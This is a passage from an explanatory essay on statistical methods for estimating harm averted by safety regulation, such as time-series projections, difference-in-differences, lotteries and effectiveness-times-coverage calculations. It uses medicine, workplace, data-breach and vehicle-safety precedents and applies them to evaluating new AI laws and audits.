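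The timing of the fall is also less clear than it seems. Gunnell and colleagues argued that medical care improves gradually and so could not explain a sudden step in late 1998. But manufacturers had begun to change their packs in January 1998, and when the researchers moved the start of the rule to that date, the step disappeared and only the downward slope remained. The slope is consistent with an effect of the rule, since smaller packs would have replaced larger ones in people's homes over many months, but it is equally consistent with better hospital care.

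Other evidence supports the idea that pack size mattered. A limit on packs should make overdoses smaller but not necessarily rarer, and the data fit this. The Oxford hospital that the team monitored treated an average of 567 paracetamol overdoses a year before 1999 and 602 a year afterwards, but an earlier study by the same group found that people took fewer tablets per overdose after the rule. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol poisoning were 61% below the projection, although this was not significant under the more cautious method.

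Buckley and Gunnell thought that the rule had probably worked, but much less well than its supporters had hoped. They cited a London study in which 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rule. Gunnell later helped produce the 765 estimate, and so was not neutral. Still, the evidence best supports a real effect of uncertain size. The rule prevented 765 deaths if nothing else would have lowered the number of deaths, but several other things probably did.

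Ireland introduced even smaller packs in October 2001, with limits of 12 tablets in ordinary shops and 24 in pharmacies. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, compared 4,858 non-fatal overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 in Ireland. In both countries, overdose amounts clustered around local pack sizes, which suggests that pack size influences how much people take. But overdoses in Ireland were no smaller overall than those in England.

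The researchers' explanation was that people in Ireland used more packs, an average of 2.63 compared with 2.07 in England. Most of this difference follows from the smaller Irish packs, because an overdose of the same size takes more packs when each holds less. It is more informative to ask how people obtained the extra packs. Investigators in Dublin had bought more than the legal limit in a single purchase at half of the pharmacies and most of the other shops they visited, so poor compliance could have cancelled the advantage of a stricter limit. The comparison does not show whether the Irish rule saved lives, since it covers only people who survived and has no Irish data from before 2001.

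### Child-resistant packaging

Studies of child-resistant packaging in the United States dealt with two of these problems more directly. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that the packaging prevented about 460 deaths of children under five from 1974 to 1992, or about 24 a year. In a later study of aspirin, he estimated that it prevented about 90 deaths.

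Rodgers controlled for how much of the drugs people consumed, which neither paracetamol team did. This matters for aspirin because doctors in the 1980s warned parents not to give it to children, due to its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Fewer homes with aspirin would mean fewer poisonings whatever the packaging, and without consumption data, Rodgers would have attributed those averted deaths to the packaging as well.

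He also controlled for general trends in safety. Homes were becoming safer for small children in many ways, so ignoring this would have overstated how many would have died without the packaging. The control is imperfect because, if parents became more careful with medicines in particular, a general measure of safety would not reflect the change, and the lives it saved would be counted as saved by the packaging. If the caps made parents careless with the same medicines, as some critics claim, the estimates already account for the resulting deaths.

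The packaging studies are more convincing than the paracetamol studies, mainly because they rule out more of the other possible explanations. Poisonings among toddlers are also easier to interpret than suicides, which depend on mental health, the economy and access to other methods. An evaluator of an AI rule would benefit from a similarly narrow outcome directly connected to what the rule requires.

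### Before-and-after tests of AI policies

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the number of cases in the AI Incident Database changed after particular events. For self-driving cars, they chose 17 events: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average incident level in the six months before with the average in the six months after, without projecting the earlier trend forward.

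With 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if no event had any effect. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected for multiple tests, and none of the 17 changes remained significant. Of the eight events they had expected to reduce incidents, three were followed by a fall, four by a rise and one by little change.

This does not show that the regulatory actions failed, because the test could have detected only a very large effect. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, or about 3.5 in a typical six-month window. A policy that halved the true number would reduce the expected count to about 1.8, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

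The suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in October 2023 is a useful check on before-and-after comparisons because its true effect is known. In California's mandatory reports, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, which reflects less driving rather than safer driving. In the media-based database, self-driving incidents increased after the suspension, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in press coverage. If a comparison using that database shows danger rising after a whole fleet is removed, it is unlikely to measure the effect of a subtler policy correctly.

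Some events were also too close together to separate their effects. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the company suspended testing within nine days. Because the database is monthly, the crash and the suspension have the same windows and show the same apparent improvement in safety, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues examined 22 policy events, using windows of only three months. They measured the number of incidents relative to what a model predicted from the availability of deepfake tools, public attention and time. This measure fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policies in August 2020, a significant change even after the correction (p = 0.002). It did not fall significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety by governments in November 2023, or after the EU AI Act entered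 into force in August 2024. They concluded that policies can work if they reach a platform that controls what people share, but that broad government frameworks cannot reach scattered and anonymous users.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the TikTok result is poor evidence for it. The database recorded very few deepfake incidents in that period, and the raw number did not fall. It averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month over the following 15 months, so the apparent improvement comes from the model's adjustments. The researchers' own search for breaks in the series also dates the decline to July 2020, the month before TikTok's update. They describe the low period that followed as "COVID-era suppression".

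The measure rose by 1.77 standard deviations in December 2019, after the Facebook Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build tools that recognise deepfakes. This increase was also significant, and almost exactly as large as the fall after TikTok's update. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have led to the discovery of more deepfakes. A simpler explanation for both results is that there are so few incidents that one or two can change the measure a lot.

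The results for government frameworks are just as weak. The Bletchley Declaration placed no legal duties on anyone. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025, so the Act required nothing of deepfake makers in the three months after August 2024. The data end in September 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, and the main duties of the New York and Illinois laws have yet to begin. These tests therefore provide no evidence about any of the three state laws. Abraham and colleagues call their deepfake comparisons descriptive and warn that other events may overlap with the comparison windows.

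### Why AI breaks the projection

A paracetamol tablet was the same product in 2009 as in 1993, but AI companies release new models every few months, and a new model may be safer than the last one or capable of new kinds of harm. If a major release falls in the same month as a new rule, the step in the equation measures the combined effect of both. A rule that requires testing before release affects only new models, so its benefits would arrive gradually as users switched. An analyst should therefore look for a change of slope, which is harder than a step to distinguish from gradual changes with other causes.

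When use grows rapidly, a straight-line projection can be badly wrong. Suppose agents cause 10 incidents a month at first and their use grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity for agents has grown. If the danger per use stays constant, there will be 46 incidents a month after one year and about 212 after two. A rule that starts at the end of the first year and halves the danger per use would reduce the 212 to 106. But an analyst who drew a straight line through 10 and 46 would expect only 82 after two years, and would conclude that the rule had added 24 incidents a month when it had prevented 106.

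Analysts can avoid this mistake by modelling percentage growth or, better, by using incidents per unit of exposure. However, projecting percentage growth can overstate the harm prevented if growth slows. If use only doubled in the second year, there would be 92 incidents a month without any rule. An analyst who had projected 212 would then credit a rule that had no effect with preventing 120 incidents a month. Reliable exposure data would remove much of this uncertainty, as Rodgers's consumption figures did for medicines.

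AI rules are also taking effect too close together for a short data series to separate their effects. The three state laws and the EU's enforcement powers start in January 2026, August 2026 and January 2027. A model would have to estimate a change in level and a change in slope at each date, plus the starting level and trend, which makes eight quantities. The last two dates are only five months apart, and many of the same companies are subject to all of these rules. If the New York and Illinois laws start together, no statistical method can separate their effects by timing alone.

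Companies also change their behaviour before a law requires it, as manufacturers did with paracetamol packs. If the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 reduced harm, that reduction is already part of the trend before SB 53, and an analyst who looks for a sudden drop in January 2026 will miss it. Starting the "after" period in 2023 would capture the reduction but would credit the law with everything the companies did voluntarily.

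## Comparing places, firms and products under different rules

A projection from one place's past cannot separate a rule's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. If a similar place didn't have the rule during that period, its record gives a rough idea of what those other changes did. Analysts can compare firms or products in the same way if some were under the rule and others were not. Economists call this a natural experiment when laws or chance, rather than researchers, determined which ones were under the rule.

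### Two groups and two periods

In the prescription example, injuries rose from 700 to 784 in the year after the state began to require testing. Suppose that a neighbouring state had no such rule, and that injuries there rose from 500 to 800:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 700 | 784 | +84 |
| State without the rule | 500 | 800 | +300 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −216 |

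Difference-in-differences subtracts the second state's change from the first state's. The result is −216, which correctly implies that the rule averted 216 injuries in this invented case.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, injuries would have risen by 300 in the first state too. Nobody can check this directly. Analysts usually look at whether the two groups moved together in several earlier years. If they did, that is reassuring but no guarantee, since something else may happen to one state in the year the rule starts. Analysts also have to decide whether "parallel" means rising by the same number or by the same percentage. The increase of 300 in the second state was a 60% rise. If injuries in the first state would also have risen by 60%, there would have been 1,120 without the rule, and the rule averted 336.

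The rule must also have no effect on the comparison group. If hospitals in the second state buy the same tested tools, injuries fall there as well, and subtracting that drop makes the rule's benefit look smaller than it is.

When a rule applies only above a cut-off, analysts can compare firms just above it with firms just below it. If a safety duty starts at 50 employees, a firm with 51 probably resembles a firm with 49 in most other ways, so a sudden drop in injury rates at 50 is a fair measure of the duty's effect. This design, called regression discontinuity, needs many firms close to the cut-off. It fails if another law starts at the same size, or if firms stay small to escape the duty. The result applies only to firms of about that size.

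Random assignment needs the fewest assumptions. If officials pick at random which firms to inspect, the inspected firms and the rest differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance is likely to produce. Governments hardly ever pick at random who must obey a law, but they sometimes pick whom to inspect that way.

### Thalidomide in Germany and the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors came to recommend it for morning sickness. It was sold in 46 countries, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations (Vargesson 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). When a company applied for approval in the United States in September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused because she considered the evidence of safety inadequate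 (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*). The United States had 17 cases and Germany had more than 2,500, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), though other counts put the German total above 5,000.

A comparison with West Germany suggests that the refusal prevented a few thousand cases. The United States had roughly four times as many births, so the German figures scale up to between 10,000 and 20,000. But German women could buy the drug for four years before doctors identified the danger in November 1961, and American sales could hardly have begun before the end of 1960. A quarter of the time brings the estimate down to between 2,500 and 5,000. Even that range is approximate, because sales could have grown faster or more slowly than in Germany.

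The comparison is crude, but it is convincing because the effect was so large. When a Munich gynaecologist described a child with these limb defects in 1959, he could find no similar case in the German literature. By August 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that such defects had become ten times as common in Hamburg and perhaps a hundred times as common in some other towns. The epidemic ended after the company withdrew the drug. Ordinary differences between German and American medicine could not explain this pattern. If an AI rule lowered incidents by a tenth, its effect would be much harder to distinguish from such differences.

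Even here, a sensible comparison between countries at first misled another German paediatrician, Weicker, because he had the wrong information about which country was exposed. By August 1961 he had collected 20 cases and found the drug mentioned in five. He ignored the connection because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used thalidomide widely, and there were no known cases in America. Open Book Publishers' *The History of Thalidomide* recounts that he rechecked his growing collection in November, after Lenz told him of his suspicions, and found 34 cases in which the mother had taken the drug.

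Some people in the United States were exposed too. The company had given 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors for supposed clinical trials. According to Arizona State University's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, 17 of whom reported having babies with malformations.

The few thousand averted cases measure the effect of Kelsey's decision, which is not quite the same as the effect of American drug law. Under that law, an application succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected it in time. The cardiologist Helen Taussig, who investigated the epidemic, was convinced that the American system would have approved the drug without Kelsey's decision. If she was right, a different reviewer applying the same law might not have prevented any of those cases.

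### One warning in four countries

Thalidomide suggests a simple contrast between countries that acted and one that had not needed to. More often, the same rule works differently from place to place. In June 2013, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the painkiller diclofenac raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events, and new warnings followed across the EU. Morales, Morant and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation*, fitted an interrupted time series to the share of people who started the drug each quarter in four countries. The figures are in percentage points:

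| Country | Trend per quarter before | Immediate change | Change in quarterly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | +0.008 (not significant) | −0.671 | −0.039 |
| Netherlands | 0.000 (not significant) | −0.417 | −0.029 |
| England | −0.019 | −0.093 | +0.013 |
| Denmark | +0.006 (not significant) | −0.038 (not significant) | −0.014 (not significant) |

The immediate drop in Scotland was seven times as large as in England, where new prescriptions were already declining. Danish doctors made some changes, such as writing shorter prescriptions, but overall they started about as many patients on the drug as before. An average of the four results would not describe any of these countries well.

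These figures also show the danger of choosing a comparison group by its results. Denmark had the same warning as Scotland, although its figures look like those of a country without one. Subtracting the Danish change from the Scottish one would measure how differently doctors responded, and would miss any effect the two countries shared. All four results concern prescriptions, and Morales and colleagues did not measure how many heart attacks the warning prevented.

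### Breach-notification laws in fifty states

The closest precedent for the state AI laws may be the laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has been lost or stolen. California's took effect in 2003. Eight states followed in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 by the end of 2009, which left five without a law. Supporters expected notified customers to protect their accounts, and companies to improve security to avoid the embarrassment of having to notify them.

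Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, extended difference-in-differences to all 50 states. Their model had this form:

log(identity theft reports) = state effect + period effect + β × law + controls + e

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California's size, and the period effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country. "Law" is 1 once a state's law applies and 0 before, so β is approximately the proportional change that came with the law. The controls included income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The data covered 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, for a total of 800 observations.

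The researchers used identity theft reports as the outcome rather than the number of data breaches, because a duty to disclose breaches raises that number by itself. Victims in every state could report identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, whether or not their state had a disclosure law. Publicity about a new law could still prompt more victims to complain, so the researchers also adjusted for newspaper coverage of identity theft. They found no sign that states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner.

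The published estimate was a 6.1% reduction. A draft by Romanosky and colleagues put it at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. The earliest version, which used data to 2006, reported no statistically supported effect, according to an announcement on the BreachExchange mailing list. A later version, with data to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. More data can legitimately change an estimate, but an evaluator who had stopped at the 2006 data would have reached a different conclusion about the same laws.

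Romanosky and colleagues described the result as a reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches, but they measured all reported identity theft. At most about 35% of known cases came from company breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, a 6.1% fall in the total would require a fall of at least 17% in breach-related theft. That is a large effect for laws that many customers seem to have ignored. In the draft, stricter laws also had no greater effect than weaker ones. The evidence favours some reduction, but probably doesn't support an estimate precise to a decimal place.

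Differences in when laws start can also bias the regression, because it partly compares states that adopt a law later with states that already have one. If the effect in the early states is still growing, the late adopters look worse than they should. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used synthetic control, a newer method that compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its earlier record. He found that a basic duty to notify customers had little effect, but a duty to notify state regulators reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. Kesari considers those laws counterproductive, though the notices may simply have led more victims to report.

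His results suggest that treating "has a law" as a single condition can mislead. Of the three state AI laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits. If incidents fell after all three came into force, legislators in a fourth state could not tell from the average effect which parts to copy.

### Medical devices approved first in Europe

Products can be compared too. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that the EU approved between 2005 and 2010. At the time, the EU generally required less clinical evidence than the United States to approve a high-risk device. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27% (62 of 232) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% (11 of 77) of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for the type of device,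 the size of the company and other factors, a device approved first in the EU was nearly three times as likely at any given time to have its first alert or recall (hazard ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

The stricter American rules may not account for the difference, because companies choose where to apply first, and a company with a promising but risky device has a reason to start where approval is easier. The 232 devices also include 103 that the United States had not approved at all. Some companies may have given up on American approval because of problems in Europe, in which case the lack of approval was a result of the recall rather than a cause. Hwang and colleagues included a separate term for the 103 devices in their model, but they could not adjust for risks that only the manufacturers knew about.

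A study within the United States shows how misleading this kind of comparison can be. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) examined 28,556 devices and found that those on the FDA's stricter approval route had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those on the easier one, and 7.3 times the hazard of the most serious recalls. The obvious explanation is that the FDA reserves the stricter route for devices that can do the most damage when they fail, not that requiring clinical trials makes devices more dangerous.

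Alerts and recalls are also an inconsistent measure of harm. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that manufacturers' safety notices in the UK rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. When researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 devices with such alerts about the evidence behind their approval, only four supplied the data. The 2.9 figure is therefore a reason to suspect that weaker approval rules let through more faulty devices, but it doesn't show how many injuries stricter rules would have prevented.

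### Workplaces inspected by lottery

Studies of workplace inspections used to face the same selection problem. Inspectors often visit after a serious accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Accident rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, so injuries may decline after a visit even if the inspection had no effect.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 others in the same industries and regions. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the study's logarithms, are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

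The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs employers keep for inspectors. Inspectors often order employers to keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. Levine told a congressional committee that large factories' reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

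Levine slightly overstated the design by calling it a randomised controlled trial. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the lottery and lost, so they had to use similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited for comparison. Some of these may have won the lottery without getting an inspection. For this reason, the US Department of Labor treated the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence "moderate". The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

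A later study by the same three researchers covered the full lottery, in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly selected workplaces from a list of the most dangerous. It followed 13,251 workplaces. Selection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, with a p-value of 0.07, according to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the study. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected in that time, and 24% of the others were inspected in the following three years, so the 3% understates the effect of an inspection. The published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

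Both lotteries can be used to measure the effect of inspections but not of the safety rules, because the rules applied to every workplace in the studies. The estimates also leave out injuries that employers prevented because they feared an inspection that never came. Randomised AI audits would have the same limits.

### Why the new AI laws are hard to compare

The AI laws seem similar to the breach laws because they also start at different times. An analyst might compare California with New York during 2026, and expect any difference between them to narrow in 2027, when New York's own law starts.

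Comparing states is difficult because developers sell the same model everywhere. If a company makes its model safer to comply with California's law and the change halves incidents, they will fall by half in California, New York and Texas alike. Measured in percentages, the difference-in-differences estimate would be zero, even though the law had prevented half of all incidents. The breach laws had a milder form of this problem. A company in Oregon had to notify its Californian customers of breaches under California's law, and if it improved its security as a result, its customers in Oregon benefited too.

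In 2014, hackers stole 56 million card numbers from customers of the retailer Home Depot. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, studied whether customers punished the company. The news affected every store at once, and the company's main rival, Lowe's, was not a suitable comparison because any customers Home Depot lost would probably have gone there. As a partial solution, they compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, since customers of the second group had no convenient alternative. Store visits changed by about 1% more in the first group, well within the margin of error. The estimate for sales was close to zero but so imprecise that a fall of 15% would also fit the data.

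For AI, the equivalent would be to compare users who depend on a model to different degrees. If a developer makes its model safer everywhere, errors should fall most in the hospitals that use it most. Comparing hospitals could measure the benefit of the change if they record how much they use the model, but it could not show whether the law caused the developer to make the change.

Comparing developers instead of places runs into a shortage of developers. Suppose that six firms build comparable models, three of them are under a rule, and incident rates fall more at all three than at any of the others. An exact permutation test asks how often chance would produce so clear a result. If the rule had no effect, any three of the six firms were equally likely to show the largest falls, and the number of possible groups of three is:

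6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Only one of the 20 groups matches the firms under the rule, so the one-sided p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible, even if each firm reports thousands of incidents. With five firms out of ten under the rule, the minimum would be 1 in 252. The test also assumes each firm was equally likely to come under the rule, which is untrue of laws that deliberately cover the largest developers. Chinese developers are the most obvious comparison group, but they have their own reporting rules.

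The thresholds in the laws don't help much either. New York's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but comparing firms just above and below that threshold would require dozens of frontier developers with revenues between, say, $400 million and $600 million. The largest developers earn many times the threshold, and they differ from small ones in their models, customers and safety staff. The press will also report more of their incidents. As with the devices on the FDA's stricter route, the firms under the strictest rules could easily have the most recorded incidents even if the rules work well.

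Computing-power thresholds are slightly more useful for comparison because they divide models as well as firms. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. A researcher could compare models just above and below either threshold, but a developer is likely to use the same safety tests on both sides, and may train a model slightly below the threshold to avoid the duties. An unusually large number of models just under 10²⁵ would be good evidence that the rule had changed developers' behaviour, but it would also make the safety comparison invalid.

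### AI rules that would be easier to compare

Rules on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, avoid several of these problems. If one state requires pharmacists to check every prescription an AI tool drafts, the checks take place in that state, and a hospital across the border can use the same tool without them. Each state has many hospitals, which can record drug errors whether or not the rule applies to them. National hospital chains might introduce the checks everywhere, but an analyst could exclude those chains.

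Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, fall somewhere in between. Since November 2025, New York has required their operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and California has done so since January 2026. Operators can apply these safeguards to everyone or only to users in those two states. Researchers could check which by sending the same messages from test accounts in several states. If a chatbot responds the same way in Ohio as in California, comparing its users in the two states won't show what the safeguards do.

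The choice of outcome matters just as much. If chatbots contribute to 2% of hospital visits for self-harm and the safeguards prevent half of those visits, total visits would fall by 1%. The breach study used eight years of data from 50 states and still had a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a similar study would almost certainly miss the effect. A narrower outcome, such as how chatbots respond to users in crisis, would be easier to measure, but researchers would have to show separately that better responses prevent self-harm.

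Self-driving cars are probably the best candidates for a comparison between states. California requires companies to obtain permits before they carry passengers without a driver, and some other states require much less. Each car is in one state at a time, and federal crash reports use the same definitions throughout the country. Rules about where, when or how fast the cars may drive have local effects that a comparison could detect. If a rule leads a company to improve its software, every state would benefit, so the comparison would miss that effect. Analysts would also need mileage from the other states, and would have to adjust for differences in traffic between cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix.

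### Drawing lots for AI audits

If auditors cannot examine every developer at once when Illinois's annual audits begin, the state could choose by lottery which ones to audit first, and compare the two groups until the second is audited. With six developers, three of them in the first group, the lottery would make the permutation test valid, but the smallest possible p-value would still be 1 in 20. A new lottery the next year would lower it to 1 in 400, if the effects of the first audits did not carry over.

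A better approach would be to choose which systems to audit by lottery within each company. If six companies each have four systems and auditors randomly pick two from each company, there are six possible pairs per company and 6⁶, or 46,656, possible results overall, which is enough for a convincing result to be possible. However, a company that learns of a weakness in one system will probably repair it in the others, as it should, and the comparison would then understate the benefit of the audits.

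The workplace studies suggest three precautions. The state should keep a list of everyone in the lottery, which the California researchers didn't have. Analysts should compare the groups as the lottery drew them, even if some audits never take place. They should also measure safety in a way that the audits don't affect, because auditors will find incidents of a kind that remain hidden in the logs of unaudited companies. They could do this by running the same tests on every system at the end of the year, as long as the developers don't know the tests in advance.

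A lottery among two dozen AI systems could reveal only a very large improvement. Even with 409 workplaces in each group, the uncertainty around a 9.4% reduction ranged from 2% to 16%. A lottery for inspections of hospitals or employers that use AI would be much more informative, because a regulator could include hundreds of them.

The main objection to a lottery is that a dangerous system may have to wait while auditors examine a safe one. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many workplace injuries if it had sent its inspectors where they would do the most good. A regulator can reduce such delays by auditing the most worrying systems immediately and using a lottery only for the rest. But OSHA's lottery also allowed the researchers to estimate where inspections prevented the most injuries.

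## Calculating averted harm from exposure and effectiveness

When developers sell the same model everywhere, an analyst may find no group unaffected by a new AI rule. The analyst can still estimate the averted harm from three quantities: how much harm a safety measure could address, how well the measure works where it is present, and how many more cases have it because of the rule. Officials have estimated the benefits of car safety standards this way for decades.

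### Multiplying forwards, dividing backwards

For each measure that a rule requires, the calculation is:

averted harm = addressable harm × effectiveness × added coverage

Suppose that AI prescription tools would injure 1,000 patients a year if none of them had any safeguards. Wrong doses would cause 600 of the injuries and dangerous drug combinations the other 400. A rule requires a safeguard against each (all the figures are invented):

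| Safeguard | Addressable injuries | Effectiveness | Coverage without the rule | Coverage with the rule | Injuries averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | 600 | 50% | 30% | 80% | 150 |
| Combination warnings | 400 | 40% | 10% | 85% | 120 |

The rule averts 270 injuries. Ignoring the fact that some tools already had the safeguards would raise the estimate to 376. The two rows can be added only because each safeguard addresses different injuries. Otherwise, the sum would count some injuries twice.

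After a rule takes effect, the records contain only the harm that remained, so the analyst has to divide that harm by one minus the rule's effectiveness to estimate what would have happened without it. For example, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that seat belts with a lap and shoulder strap reduce the risk of death in a car by 45%. If 100 people died while wearing these belts, then 100 / (1 − 0.45), or about 182, would have died without them, so the belts saved about 82 people. Multiplying the 100 recorded deaths by 45% would underestimate the number saved as 45.

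### Taking the safety equipment out of American cars

Kahane worked for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, which has recorded every fatal crash since 1975. For each death, he identified the safety technologies in the vehicle and calculated how many people would have died without them. In the calculation, he removed the technologies one at a time, starting with the newest, until the vehicle was only as safe as a model from the 1950s.

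His worked example concerns belted drivers who died in head-on crashes with other vehicles:

| Step | Effectiveness of the technology | Deaths | Lives credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that occurred | | 381 | |
| Remove the frontal air bags | 25.3% | 510 | 129 |
| Remove the seat belts | 42% | 879 | 369 |
| Replace the energy-absorbing steering columns with rigid ones | 12.1% | 1,000 | 121 |

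Together the three technologies saved 619 of the 1,000 drivers. Adding the percentages would give 794, which is too high because an air bag cannot save a driver whom the belt has already saved.

The order of removal doesn't change the total, but it changes how much credit each technology gets. Removing the belts while keeping the air bags raises deaths from 381 to 657, so the belts get credit for saving 276 lives instead of 369. For 2012, the agency's official estimate, which removes only the belts, was 12,174 lives saved, while Kahane's method gave 15,485. The official figure is a better estimate of how many more people would die if everyone stopped wearing belts, while Kahane's is one way of dividing the whole programme's benefit among the technologies.

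Vehicle safety technologies saved an estimated 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The estimated number of lives saved per year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

### How the agency measured effectiveness

The percentages come from real crashes. By 2014, NHTSA had published 82 evaluations, most of which compared vehicles built just before a technology arrived with vehicles built just after. The later vehicles already had all the older equipment, so each percentage measures what the new technology added. Kahane could therefore apply the percentages one after another without counting lives twice.

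The evaluation of side air bags had to account for differences in who drove the cars, where, and how much. Analysts compared 36,933 deaths of people sitting on the side that was hit with 36,295 deaths of pedestrians and cyclists. Side air bags cannot protect pedestrians or cyclists, so those deaths indicate how dangerous the driving was. Bags that protected both head and chest reduced the risk of death by 31.3% (95% confidence interval 25.0% to 37.1%). A simpler check used car models that went straight from no side air bags to this type. Deaths per 1,000 people in side-impact crashes fell from 3.22 to 2.20, a reduction of 31.8%.

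Effectiveness also depends on which outcome is measured. Antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), so they add nothing to the 613,501 lives saved.

Kahane counted a technology only if its effect on deaths was statistically significant. The metal guards that stop cars from sliding under the back of a lorry trailer appeared to cut deaths in such crashes by 27%, but only Florida's crash records gave the age of the trailer, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. Kahane's total therefore includes no lives saved by the guards, which is probably an underestimate. But estimates that reach significance with little data tend to have been helped by chance, so the percentages for those technologies may be too high.

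### Why the total is smaller than the fall in deaths

Deaths per mile among occupants of cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. At the 1960 rate, about 113,000 occupants would have died in 2012 instead of 21,696. In a simple before-and-after comparison, vehicle technology would therefore appear to have saved about 91,000 lives in 2012, more than three times Kahane's estimate.

The difference comes from everything else that changed. Motorways replaced more dangerous roads, the young drivers of the 1960s grew older, more people lived in cities, and emergency care improved. Kahane calculated that vehicle technology lowered the risk by 56% and all other changes lowered it by 57%:

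1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.57) = 0.81

He calculated the 57% as what remained after dividing out the effect of the vehicle technologies, so any error in their estimated effectiveness shifts it in the opposite direction.

The number of lives saved also depends on how much people drive. It fell from 30,312 in 2007 to 26,098 in 2011 because people were driving less, particularly in risky conditions. Yet cars became safer over the same period, and the technologies prevented a growing share of potential deaths. AI use is more likely to grow, and if it doubles every year, a safeguard that gradually becomes less effective could still appear to prevent more harm each year.

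Kahane calls one step in his method "a leap of faith": nobody can identify the people whom the technologies saved. He also points out that without seat belts and air bags, the public might have demanded stricter licensing and lower speed limits, and some people might have avoided driving late on weekend nights. Deaths would then have risen less than his calculation implies. (The possibility that drivers take more risks in safer cars is a separate problem.)

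This objection applies even more strongly to an estimate from another study, which Jensen (2018) reported in *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*. The study estimated that all road safety measures, including the enforcement of drink-driving laws, prevented 5.8 million American deaths from 1968 to 2015. That is an average of about 120,000 a year, on top of the deaths that occurred. It is hard to believe that the country would have done nothing about so many deaths for half a century.

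### Equipment that manufacturers would have fitted anyway

Kahane's total covers technologies whether or not a rule required them. It includes seat belts that manufacturers installed before the first federal standards in 1968 and devices that no standard has ever required, such as those that tighten a belt at the start of a crash.

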